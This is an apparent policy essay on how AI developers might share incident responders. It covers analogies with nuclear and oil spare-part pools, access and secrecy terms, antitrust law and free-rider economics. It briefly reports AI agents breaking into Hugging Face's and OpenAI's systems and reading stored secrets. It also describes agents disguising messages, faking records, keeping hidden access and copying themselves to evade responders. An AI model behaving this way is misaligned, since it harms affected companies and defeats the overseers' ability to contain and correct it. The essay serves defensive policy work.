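The nuclear industry had a voluntary pool of spare parts long before Fukushima. The organisation behind SAFER had stored and maintained expensive parts for about 30 years, and half of the country's nuclear utilities were already members. A plant waiting for a part loses money every day, so members had a commercial reason to pay. When the NRC's order came, the industry could build on the pool's existing contracts, warehouses and staff.

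Both voluntary pools deal with problems that members expect to have, while the fleets and warehouses, which are backed by law, exist for disasters that most members will never cause. If AI follows the same pattern, developers might voluntarily share investigators and tools for ordinary incidents, but a large reserve for a catastrophe would probably need a legal duty. The spare transformer programme is a partial exception, because utilities created it for a rare event though no law required them to join.

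This section covers only a few cases, all of them pools that survived. Companies may have discussed many others that never started, with or without a threat of regulation. A law can also fail to produce cooperation. After 1975, every reactor operator was financially exposed to accidents at the others' plants, but operators did not create INPO or an effective mutual until after Three Mile Island. This is one reason Trout has doubts about relying on shared liability alone in AI.

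### What companies still have to keep

Nuclear power offers the strongest evidence that shared capacity supplements a company's own. A plant has to rely on its own equipment until SAFER's arrives, so it would still need its on-site pumps even if SAFER doubled its stock. Electric utilities keep their own crews for ordinary faults and the first hours of a storm. MSRC's founders likewise meant it to supplement local cooperatives and contractors, not replace them.

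For large, rarely used equipment, however, a pool can replace most of what a company would otherwise own. An oil shipper can meet much of its legal duty by naming MSRC in its plan, without buying any skimming vessels. A small drilling company doesn't need its own capping stack. Grid Assurance may lead some subscribers to buy fewer transformers. Pooling saves the most money on this kind of equipment, so there is little reason to object to it in principle.

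A company that can call on shared help may also cut what it needs in the first hours of an incident. Nuclear operators can't do this because the NRC requires equipment at each plant as well as a source of outside help. Electric utilities have more freedom, and one that relies too heavily on borrowed crews could be short of people when a storm covers several states. An AI pool would need a rule like the NRC's, under which a developer could count the shared team towards its response plan only if it could already halt its own agents and preserve the evidence.

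### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These industries can share equipment because much of it is standard. Companies generally use the same fittings on subsea wells, so a capping stack can serve wells that different companies drilled. Repair crews can work on another utility's power lines after a short briefing. But each AI developer has its own training systems, monitors and emergency controls, and changes them often. US nuclear reactors also differ a great deal, and the nuclear survey helped the industry find a set of equipment that suited most of them. A similar survey could help AI developers agree on the common log formats and emergency controls suggested earlier.

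The hardware in these pools also changes slowly. The capping stacks of 2011 were mostly adapted from valves that drillers had used for years, and a diesel pump bought in 2014 can still cool a reactor. Inspecting a warehouse every six years may be reasonable for pumps, but AI has changed faster. Six years before the attack on Hugging Face, AI models mostly wrote text, and no developer had agents that could break into another company's network.

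Nuclear planners had decades of records and knew where earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were likely, so they had a reasonable basis for sizing their reserve to respond at four reactors at once. Nobody can yet say how many developers a single AI incident might affect, or how large it might be. Experience isn't always enough, since the oil industry had long experience of blowouts and still prepared for the wrong kind of disaster before 2010. An AI agent, unlike spilled oil, may also try to hide by disguising its messages, faking its records or keeping a way back into a system after responders think they have removed it.

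AI incidents can also require a faster response than nuclear ones. SAFER has 24 hours to respond because a nuclear plant can keep its reactors cool in the meantime. On 19 July, OpenAI had less than three hours before agents read its stored secrets. SAFER's timetable would therefore suit only the slowest tier of an AI reserve, such as extra servers.

Physical accidents also happen in a particular place, which makes outside help possible. Utilities send crews from areas that a storm has missed, and the warehouses in Memphis and Phoenix are too far apart for one natural disaster to close both. But a fault in software that AI developers share could affect companies in California, London and Beijing at once, along with any response team that used the same software. An AI pool would therefore have to separate itself from its members in other ways, for example by using different cloud providers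 and monitoring tools, and by keeping some equipment disconnected until responders need it.

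## Access, secrecy and competition law

An outside responder at an AI developer can't do much until someone there grants access to the company's systems, whereas a nuclear plant can use a borrowed pump as soon as its staff connect it. On 19 July, an outside team might still have been waiting for accounts when OpenAI's agents read its stored secrets.

### What outsiders would need

In the first hours, responders need live logs, a staff member who can explain them, and the authority to stop a run or a quick way to reach someone who has it. Access to the model usually matters later, when investigators try to reproduce the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar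 behaviour. METR also wants them to test what happens when a developer leaves out part of the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so most of this can wait until after containment.

The visits to OpenAI by METR and Redwood show how long an unprepared team takes to start working effectively. Safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol hindered the analysis until OpenAI supplied a version without them. OpenAI also let the team process ten times as much text per minute on the third visit as on the first. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, and the investigators built a way to estimate them only on the second visit, which began on 5 August. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each further dataset.

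A team with a prior agreement could have solved most of these problems before July. It might have told the staff on duty which logs to check, although the staff could still have stopped the tests faster than the team could. An outsider's power to stop a run matters mainly when nobody at the developer answers or the developer refuses to stop it.

### Why a developer would hesitate

Logs can reveal how a company trains its models. METR (2026) puts model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four classes of data. An engineer on loan from a competitor would see some of this information and would still remember any useful training method after returning to their own company. The host company would find it hard to prove that the engineer had used it there.

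Outsiders can also have weaker security than the developer. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to publicly available models, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work also uses huge amounts of computing. In May, attackers probed its public systems when a database there contained some sensitive model output, which METR had included by mistake. METR believes nobody took the output. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and made its credentials expire sooner.

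Neither attack reached any model weights, but both show why a developer might worry about a team with working accounts at six developers. Such a team would be a very attractive target, and a single theft could expose all six developers. Keeping the accounts switched off until an incident would reduce this risk, but someone would need to be available to switch them on, even at night.

Liability is another reason for lawyers to keep outsiders away, because a responder's notes could end up with a regulator or with someone suing the developer. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, and it plans to subpoena other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

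Responders can also damage evidence by restarting a server or deleting an agent's files. After its March incident, METR stopped the affected machine and copied its contents, then copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it. An outside team would need to do the same and record who had handled each copy, or a defence lawyer could argue that the responders had changed the evidence. These steps take time, and the agent may still be spreading while responders carry them out.

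### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, though no law required it to. The agreement of 29 July limited them to seven questions. Six closely matched questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer could partly excuse OpenAI, but the question was fair because many of the agents had impossible tasks.

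The investigators could not examine three of METR's published topics: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were able to speak with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

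The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. The company withheld details of how it had trained and used the main model, as well as some figures. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators state at the top of the published report that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because they could have used it to warn readers of such redactions.

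Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee, but it depends on good relations with the companies it examines. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could refuse access next time.

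The investigators noted in their second draft that their data was incomplete, and in response OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set. A company that wants a credible report has a reason to cooperate. The narrow scope probably did more harm than the redactions, because readers can't learn anything about questions the investigators weren't allowed to ask.

### Agreements made in advance

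A contract signed before an incident could settle who may enter, what they may see and what they may publish. It could let the developer redact details of security flaws and trade secrets from a report, but not criticism. It could also have saved METR and Redwood most of the nine days they lost in July. But if a developer breaks the contract during an emergency, a court might take months to act.

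Advance contracts can also weaken legal secrecy. Companies often hire forensic firms through their lawyers so they can withhold the findings in court. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic firm's report on a data breach. The bank already had a contract with the firm for such work, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit. A developer could ask for two reports, one for responders and one for its lawyers, but this would take investigators more time.

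The second remedy is to use vetted responders who do not currently work for any developer. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a responder may still own shares in a former employer or hope for a job at the company under investigation. A charter could ban holding such shares and taking such jobs for a year or two, although this would shrink an already small group of candidates. Vetting also does not prevent carelessness. The METR researcher whose server exposed the key had no access to sensitive models and had set up an insecure application.

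Outsiders can also work entirely inside the developer's systems, as METR and Redwood did, so that logs and weights never leave. The developer then controls what the outsiders see, and agents may have tampered with the same systems. Cross-checking findings with another company's model, as the federal practices recommend, is also harder because it could mean sending private transcripts to a competitor. Using an open-weight model on an isolated machine would avoid this, if the model were capable enough.

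Joint drills are also useful after a member has joined, because a developer's systems and staff change. A drill every three months would reveal some of the accounts and contacts that no longer work. It would not show how the chief executive will behave when stopping a real training run could delay a product. Drills also expose a developer's weaknesses to people who may later work for its competitors, so the developer has to trust the team before practising with it.

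The fifth remedy is legal protection for shared information. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protected companies that exchanged technical signs of a cyberattack, including from antitrust claims, but it was set to expire in 2025, and Congress at first extended it only for months at a time. The law is also much better suited to sharing server names than to sharing transcripts of an agent's reasoning.

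If the protection is too broad, a developer could use it to hide negligence from its victims. The US rule for air crash investigations is a sensible compromise. People suing an airline cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would let responders write frankly about mistakes and still let victims such as Hugging Face obtain the logs.

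In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, which would combine several of these remedies. He committed Anthropic to doing this. Holland & Knight, a law firm, notes that the evaluators would report incidents in real time and that each company can adopt the arrangement without coordinating with competitors. Like the resident auditors that Wasil and colleagues want, the evaluators would already be in place when an incident began. However, the company could presumably end the arrangement, and evaluators who work alongside its engineers every day may become reluctant to criticise them.

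### US antitrust law

Developers that pool responders also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

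Sharing responders should normally fall under the rule of reason, because it helps companies restore their services and does not set prices or stop anyone from releasing a model. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists safety initiatives and shared computing among collaborations that can promote competition. The main danger is what the companies might learn about each other. If a responder told Google that OpenAI's next model would be three months late, Google could slow down or raise its prices. Responders therefore need strict limits on what they pass on.

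Agreeing to slow development, even for good reasons, is much riskier. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a formal agreement to pause as a limit on output and therefore illegal per se. He sees little concern with a pause that each company decides on separately. A middle option is for each company to sign its own contract with the same auditor, which would decide when to trigger pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test could still halt a competitor's work.

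Safety may not be an adequate defence. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. He thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation.

During a common-cause incident, a shared response team could drift from an agreement to share safety information into an agreement to limit development. Suppose it finds a dangerous flaw in software that all six developers use. It can safely send each of them the evidence and recommend a fix. But if the six chief executives then agree on a call to stop training until Monday, they have agreed to limit development, however briefly. The legally safer course is for each company to decide for itself and record its own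 reasons. The drawback is that some might continue training.

The team's power to pause a run when nobody at the developer answers is easier to justify, since it affects only the run that is causing harm. But a team owned by competitors should hand the decision back as soon as someone there responds, and it should have no say over the release date. Open membership rules also help, since in 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative, because its rules let member newspapers keep out their competitors.

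**The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** gives some joint ventures partial protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. Its members can still lose an antitrust suit, but if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses rather than the usual three times as much.

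The Act covers joint research, testing and production, so a programme to develop forensic tools should fit well. It is less certain that the Act covers emergency response. Lawyers could argue that a response team jointly produces a service, but Congress did not write the Act with such teams in mind. The Act also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would not help much with a pacing agreement.

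There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called collaborations that help competition "not only permissible but also encouraged", as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports. But his department has intervened in cases about a service that compares data from competing companies, so sending information through a third party is not automatically safe.

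CEI, a free-market think tank, wants the new guidelines to explicitly protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, proposes protecting research collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 25%. That would help small developers share a night desk, but the combined share of the largest ones would probably exceed the limit. Guidelines also would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

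### The pacing lawsuit and the Accord

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's essay, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees at several developers about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

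The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint therefore poses little direct threat to a shared response team. It is still an open question whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. The court has refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

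The case could still discourage cooperation. If it goes forward, the plaintiffs can ask for messages between the companies, and lawyers may tell staff to check with them before contacting a competitor. During an incident, an hour's wait for a lawyer could matter a great deal. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is probably right about separate evaluators or a response team, but an agreed slowdown may need a waiver.

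The White House Accord does little to reduce the companies' antitrust risk. Its signatories agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but the published wording contains no antitrust waiver. President Trump's signature might help the companies show that they had a legitimate purpose, but it would not give them immunity, which only Congress could reliably provide. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that companies were not protected just because officials knew about their scheme and tacitly approved it.

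EU law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that promote technical progress if customers share the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. An exemption for joint research covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong. A response team serving both markets would need advice on both sets of rules.

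### When a member refuses

The opposite danger is that the body can't act when a member refuses to cooperate. Suppose a developer's agent is moving through a hospital supplier's network, and the developer's lawyers turn the response team away. The body could sue or expel the developer, but neither would stop the agent immediately. The team could still help the supplier, ask the cloud provider to cut the agent off and warn other possible victims. But without the developer's logs, it might miss other systems the agent had reached.

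Developers could give the team stronger powers over its members, but this increases the antitrust risk. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that competitors made an agreement. For pauses, he prefers a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. The same reasoning would apply to a law requiring developers to admit responders after a serious incident.

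Consent still has some advantages. OpenAI's researchers answered METR's questions during a very busy period, and they might have said less under subpoena with a lawyer beside them. A team widely seen as an arm of the police would also get fewer early calls about minor problems. It makes sense to rely on consent for ordinary help and keep compulsory powers for refusals and the later investigation.

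The charter could connect the two by requiring the duty officer to tell a named public authority within an hour if a member refuses entry. A developer would then know that turning the team away could bring in an authority with more power. The United States does not yet have such an authority. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena, who proposed the federal investigator, found no government agency with both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident. For now, the duty officer would probably have to call the FBI.

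## Why developers may underpay for a shared team

A developer willing to let outside responders into its systems may still hope that its competitors will pay for the responders. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers invest too little in responding to incidents together because a few companies would bear the cost while the benefits spread widely. By contrast, developers have written detailed policies for preventing incidents.

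Mengesha gives several reasons a developer may spend too little on incident response. Moving fast wins it customers, while preparing for a disaster mostly helps other people. A developer also has reason to keep its plans vague, because writing down exactly when it would shut off a model gives up some freedom to decide later and some bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Warning systems need constant upkeep, and once neglected they stop giving useful warnings, which makes them look like an even worse use of money. Mengesha's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure what developers spend on response.

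### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's systems but has not managed to improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps between the plans, which it could keep confidential among the participants.

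Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power, or eligibility for government contracts. They would also put up a bond or take out insurance, which they would forfeit if a trigger in their own plan occurred and they failed to act. For example, a developer would lose its money if it had promised to admit outside responders and its lawyers then turned them away.

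The bond encourages a developer to keep its promise but not to make a generous one. A developer that promises two engineers and lends two would not forfeit its bond, even if the incident needed twenty. The authority would therefore have to set a minimum contribution or make the rewards for better plans quite large.

Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has occurred. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff judged the agent's probing too minor to stop a test, so they would probably have decided that their plan did not apply yet. The bond would work better if an outside reviewer with access to the logs made that decision. Mengesha warns that companies may file detailed plans that they cannot and do not intend to carry out. He still prefers an imperfect registry now to a perfect one later, and thinks it could start with a set of scenarios, some willing companies, a reviewer and regular tabletop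 exercises, though this version would have no bond.

### What a dollar returns to the company that pays it

In a hypothetical example, six identical developers each decide whether to pay $10 million into a shared team. Every dollar paid saves each of the six 30 cents in damage and lost business. Each developer is tempted not to pay because a dollar it contributes saves the group $1.80 but saves the developer itself only 30 cents.

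| Developers that pay | Net result for each payer | Gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No payers | $0 |
| 1 | −$7 million | $3 million |
| 3 | −$1 million | $9 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $12 million |
| 5 | $5 million | $15 million |
| 6 | $8 million | No non-payers |

If all six pay, each gains $8 million. But a developer that drops out while the other five pay gains $15 million, because it keeps its $10 million and gives up only $3 million of savings. Dropping out leaves a developer $7 million better off however many others pay. If all six reason this way, nobody pays and nobody gains, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Four developers could still profit from running the pool without the other two, but each of the four would do better by leaving.

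These figures leave out savings to people outside the industry. Even if six developers cooperated perfectly, they would stop adding money once another dollar saved them less than a dollar in total, though that dollar might have saved a hospital much more.

The result changes if one developer has much more at stake. Suppose the largest saves $1.20 for every dollar in the pool, perhaps because it runs more agents and has more customers to lose, while the other five still save 30 cents each. The largest then saves more than it spends even if it pays alone. Its $10 million saves it $12 million, and each of the others saves $3 million without paying.

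The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared benefit to justify paying for all of it. The smaller members then tend to exploit the larger one, since they know it will pay anyway.

A team with one payer would probably still be too small, because each extra responder usually adds less than the one before. Suppose a second $10 million would save the largest developer 80 cents per dollar and each of the others 20 cents. The group would save $18 million, but the largest developer would lose $2 million by paying for it alone, so it would stop at the first $10 million. The largest developer might also expect to control a team it funded alone, which would make it harder to enforce the charter's rule that payment doesn't affect who gets help first.

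### Detection, containment and tools

In this game, protection depends on how much the developers pay in total. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that some shared benefits depend instead on the smallest contribution. If every household maintains its own stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest point. Other benefits depend only on the best effort, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everyone.

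Hirshleifer found that underpayment is milder than usual when protection depends on the weakest member, and worse when it depends on the best one. If a household neglects its part of a sea wall, its own home floods along with its neighbours' homes, so each household has a reason to match the others. When one member's success is enough to protect everyone, each has a reason to wait for someone else to succeed.

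**Detection** mostly depends on the developer with the weakest monitoring. If five developers monitor their agents well and a sixth doesn't, a dangerous agent is most likely to escape from the sixth. The other five might therefore protect themselves better by paying for the sixth's monitoring than by improving their own. Recognising a new kind of threat is an exception, because one company that understands the threat can warn the rest.

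Containment is closer to the total-effort case. Cancelling credentials, searching records and helping victims take many hours, and each extra responder gets more done, so the six-developer game applies most directly here. But if agents could copy themselves to new machines, containment would depend more on the weakest member, because one cloud provider that left a copy running could undo everyone else's work.

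Success in tool-building depends on the best single effort, since all six developers can use copies of one good program. Without a pool, each might wait for another to build it, or several might build the same thing in secret. Developers could avoid both problems by jointly paying for one tool, so a new pool could sensibly start with tools.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that people in laboratory experiments behaved much as this theory predicts under all three rules when they chose in turn, but got only part of the way to the ideal result when they chose at the same time. Developers might therefore do better by announcing their payments one after another. This should help most with detection, where each can match the previous payment. With tools, however, the first developer to announce could say that it will pay nothing.

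### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Developers also don't know how large a team they need to prevent a catastrophe. Experiments about climate change suggest that this kind of uncertainty can badly damage cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, every member lost €15 from a separate fund. Players made nonbinding pledges before they contributed.

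When players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when only its size was uncertain, at anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the number of chips required could be anything from 100 to 200, groups bought an average of 77, compared with 151 when they knew the target. Nine of those ten groups were certain to suffer the loss.

Uncertainty makes each chip less valuable to the person buying it. If the target could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20, much less than the €1 that the more expensive chips cost. In a range of ten chips, one more chip lowers the chance by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 including the payment, so buying it is worthwhile if the others do their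 part. The chip's value equals its €1 cost at a range of 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by €0.95.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changes around that point. They reported results for 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

| Chips needed | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
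|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The results for the known target and the widest range match those from 2012, so the later paper probably reuses those groups. The narrower ranges still provide new evidence, and cooperation deteriorated where the theory predicted it would.

Both experiments gave players only one chance to contribute. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six could contribute over ten rounds. With a known target of $120, 90% of groups reached it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132, and 70% of these reached $120, but only 20% reached $132,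 the amount that guaranteed meeting the target. With ten groups per condition, the improvement from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant.

A group that knows its target may still miss it if the target is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports an online experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Every group reached a known target that required half of its money, but only 64% reached one that required three quarters. Uncertainty about the target lowered these success rates to 80% and 28%.

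The experiments apply only partly to AI. Developers are large companies with unequal stakes, and unlike the players, they can sign contracts and exclude those that don't pay. Protection may also have no sharp threshold, since a team that is slightly too small can still limit the damage. The players' task was easier in one respect, because they knew the range of possible targets, while nobody has a reliable range for AI incidents.

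A contract could replace the unknown threshold with a known one. The developers might agree to fund two teams of 38 or 39 people, with nobody paying unless all six sign. Each would then know that refusing to sign meant having no team. This would make it easier to raise the money, but the developers still would not know whether two teams were enough.

The results of these experiments support Mengesha's bond more than they support publishing plans. He cites the 2014 experiment to support his registry, because he thinks developers would invest more if they could see how others planned to respond. But players in these experiments could see each other's pledges, and under the widest uncertainty most gave less than they had pledged.

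### Sending the wrong people

A member can pay its full share and still free-ride by sending weaker staff. Suppose the six developers lend people to the team instead of hiring responders for it. Two teams need 77 people, or about 13 from each developer. A manager choosing them will be tempted to keep the best engineers for the company's daily work and send people who are easier to spare. The other members may not notice until an incident, because they can tell little from job titles about how well someone can trace a runaway agent.

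Members may also recall their staff in a crisis. If only one developer is in trouble, this does little harm, because it takes back 13 people and the other 64 remain. In a common-cause incident, all six developers have a reason to recall their staff at the same time, and the team could disappear when they need it most.

Hiring responders directly would solve both problems, but developers could then easily recruit from the team. After a year of incidents at six companies, its best investigators would be very valuable to developers, and one of them could probably offer far more money than the team does. That developer would get a trained expert, and the others would have to pay for a replacement.

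A ban on recruiting from the team would be legally risky, because US antitrust authorities have prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire each other's staff. A ban might be lawful if a genuine joint venture needed it, but lawyers would have to check. The charter could instead require several months' notice from responders and offer them a bonus for staying three years. If members lend staff, the team's leader should be able to reject people who fail a practical test, and members should give up the right to recall their staff during an incident.

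### Less care at home

A shared team also creates moral hazard, because a developer that can count on being rescued may take fewer precautions of its own. Trout explains that the size of this effect in insurance depends mainly on how much of the loss the policy covers. With a response team, it should likewise depend mainly on how much the team reduces the developer's losses by making incidents shorter and cheaper.

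Suppose a developer can spend $2 million a year on extra checks of its network gateways, which would lower its yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. An incident would cost it $60 million, so the checks would save it an average of $3 million a year and are worth buying. If a shared team halved the cost of an incident to $30 million, the checks would save only $1.5 million a year, so the developer would have a financial reason to drop them. Dropping them would double the chance of an incident for everyone its agents might harm.

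A deductible, the part of a loss that the insured party pays itself, would restore some of the incentive. In this example, the developer would keep the checks if it had to pay the team more than $10 million per incident. With a $15 million deductible, an incident would cost the developer $45 million, and the checks would save it $2.25 million a year. The developer would still benefit from the team, because an incident would cost it $60 million without one.

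However, a developer facing a $15 million bill might wait before calling for help. Reports and the first day of help should therefore be free, and members that call late should pay more. The bill should also depend on the company's size, since $15 million would hardly affect Google but could bankrupt a start-up.

Minimum standards, such as the earlier requirements for a working shutdown and enough in-house responders, avoid this problem because they apply before anything goes wrong. They work well for controls that an inspector can test, but an inspector will find it harder to check whether managers listen to a worried engineer. It is probably best to combine standards with a deductible, because the deductible gives the developer a reason to take care even where nobody can check.

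Moral hazard is a weaker objection to a response team than to full insurance. A developer would still suffer most of the damage to its reputation and any delay to its next model. Even without a shared team, it may count on outside help. Trout describes "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to bail it out. A developer that considers itself too important to fail might already think this way.

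### The open letter of August 2026

The summer's incidents tested whether developers would pay for collective defence. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations backed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its supporters included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, security companies such as CrowdStrike, and banks such as Citi, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. They warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more common within months.

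Kumari's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* points out that the letter was more specific than most earlier appeals because it assigned tasks to each group. Frontier AI companies were to provide "significant funding", along with access to models, training and practical support, especially for infrastructure operators with little money. But the letter named no sum, set no deadline and did not divide the cost between the companies. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* also notes that there were no monetary commitments.

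This fits the prediction that companies will readily support a shared goal but avoid promising money for it. It also resembles how students with an uncertain target behaved in 2012. They proposed higher group totals than students with a known target, but then gave about half as much.

The letter is a weak test, though. Companies rarely set budgets in open letters, and a text that has to satisfy more than 100 organisations is likely to be vague. Some supporters would receive the money or sell the services it paid for, so their signatures are poor evidence of willingness to pay. The letter also concerned cyber defence in general, and it doesn't include what the companies gave separately. A clearer test would be to ask the largest developers to fund a shared team with a stated budget and see how many sign a contract.

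Kumari also describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which brings together companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure critical software with frontier AI. Anthropic has said it will share what it learns with the wider industry. Hirshleifer's and Olson's theories would lead us to expect this kind of cooperation, since one company with a strong interest can take the lead on tools and others can benefit. It is less clear that anyone would volunteer to keep responders on duty every weekend.

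### Why developers might pay after all

In the six-developer game, each company chooses only once. Real developers would decide every year, and a small group can easily see who hasn't paid. Suppose all six pay until one drops out, and the others then stop paying for good. The company that drops out gains $7 million that year and loses $8 million in every later year. It does better to keep paying if it values a dollar next year at more than about 47 cents today.

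Most companies would meet that condition easily. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its competitors within two years might not, because it would have little reason to care whether they cooperated afterwards. The threat to close the team may also be hard to believe, since the five remaining members would still gain $5 million each by continuing without the sixth. Repeating the decision didn't solve the problem in the 2025 experiment either. Groups with an uncertain target contributed less as the rounds went on, though they still gave an average of $101, compared with $119 in groups that knew the target.

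Shared reputation gives developers another reason to pay, but its effect is easy to overstate. If one company's disaster would damage trust in all six, each dollar spent on the team might save every developer 50 cents instead of 30. The group would gain more, but a company would still lose 50 cents on each dollar it paid. Reputation helps more by giving developers a reason to watch each other and complain when one pays too little. Lasting pools such as INPO have usually also relied on a regulator or a clear commercial benefit.

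Excluding non-payers is probably the most useful remedy, because it reduces what a company gains by staying out. If five developers pay, the pool has $50 million. A sixth that joins gains $8 million after its own payment. If it stays out, it still benefits from a safer industry, but if that benefit is 10 cents for each dollar in the pool, it gains only $5 million. Joining is therefore better as long as a company that doesn't pay gets less than 16 of the 30 cents.

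Members could withhold tools and drills from non-members, but they would struggle to refuse help if a non-member's agent threatened the members' own systems. The team could respond and charge the non-member several times the normal cost, but the non-member would have to agree to that price before work started. If it refused, the members might still decide to help for free.

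## Ways to divide the cost

Developers that agree to fund a shared team still have to divide the bill. The rule they choose affects who joins, how careful members are, and whether the team has money when an incident starts. They have seven main options.

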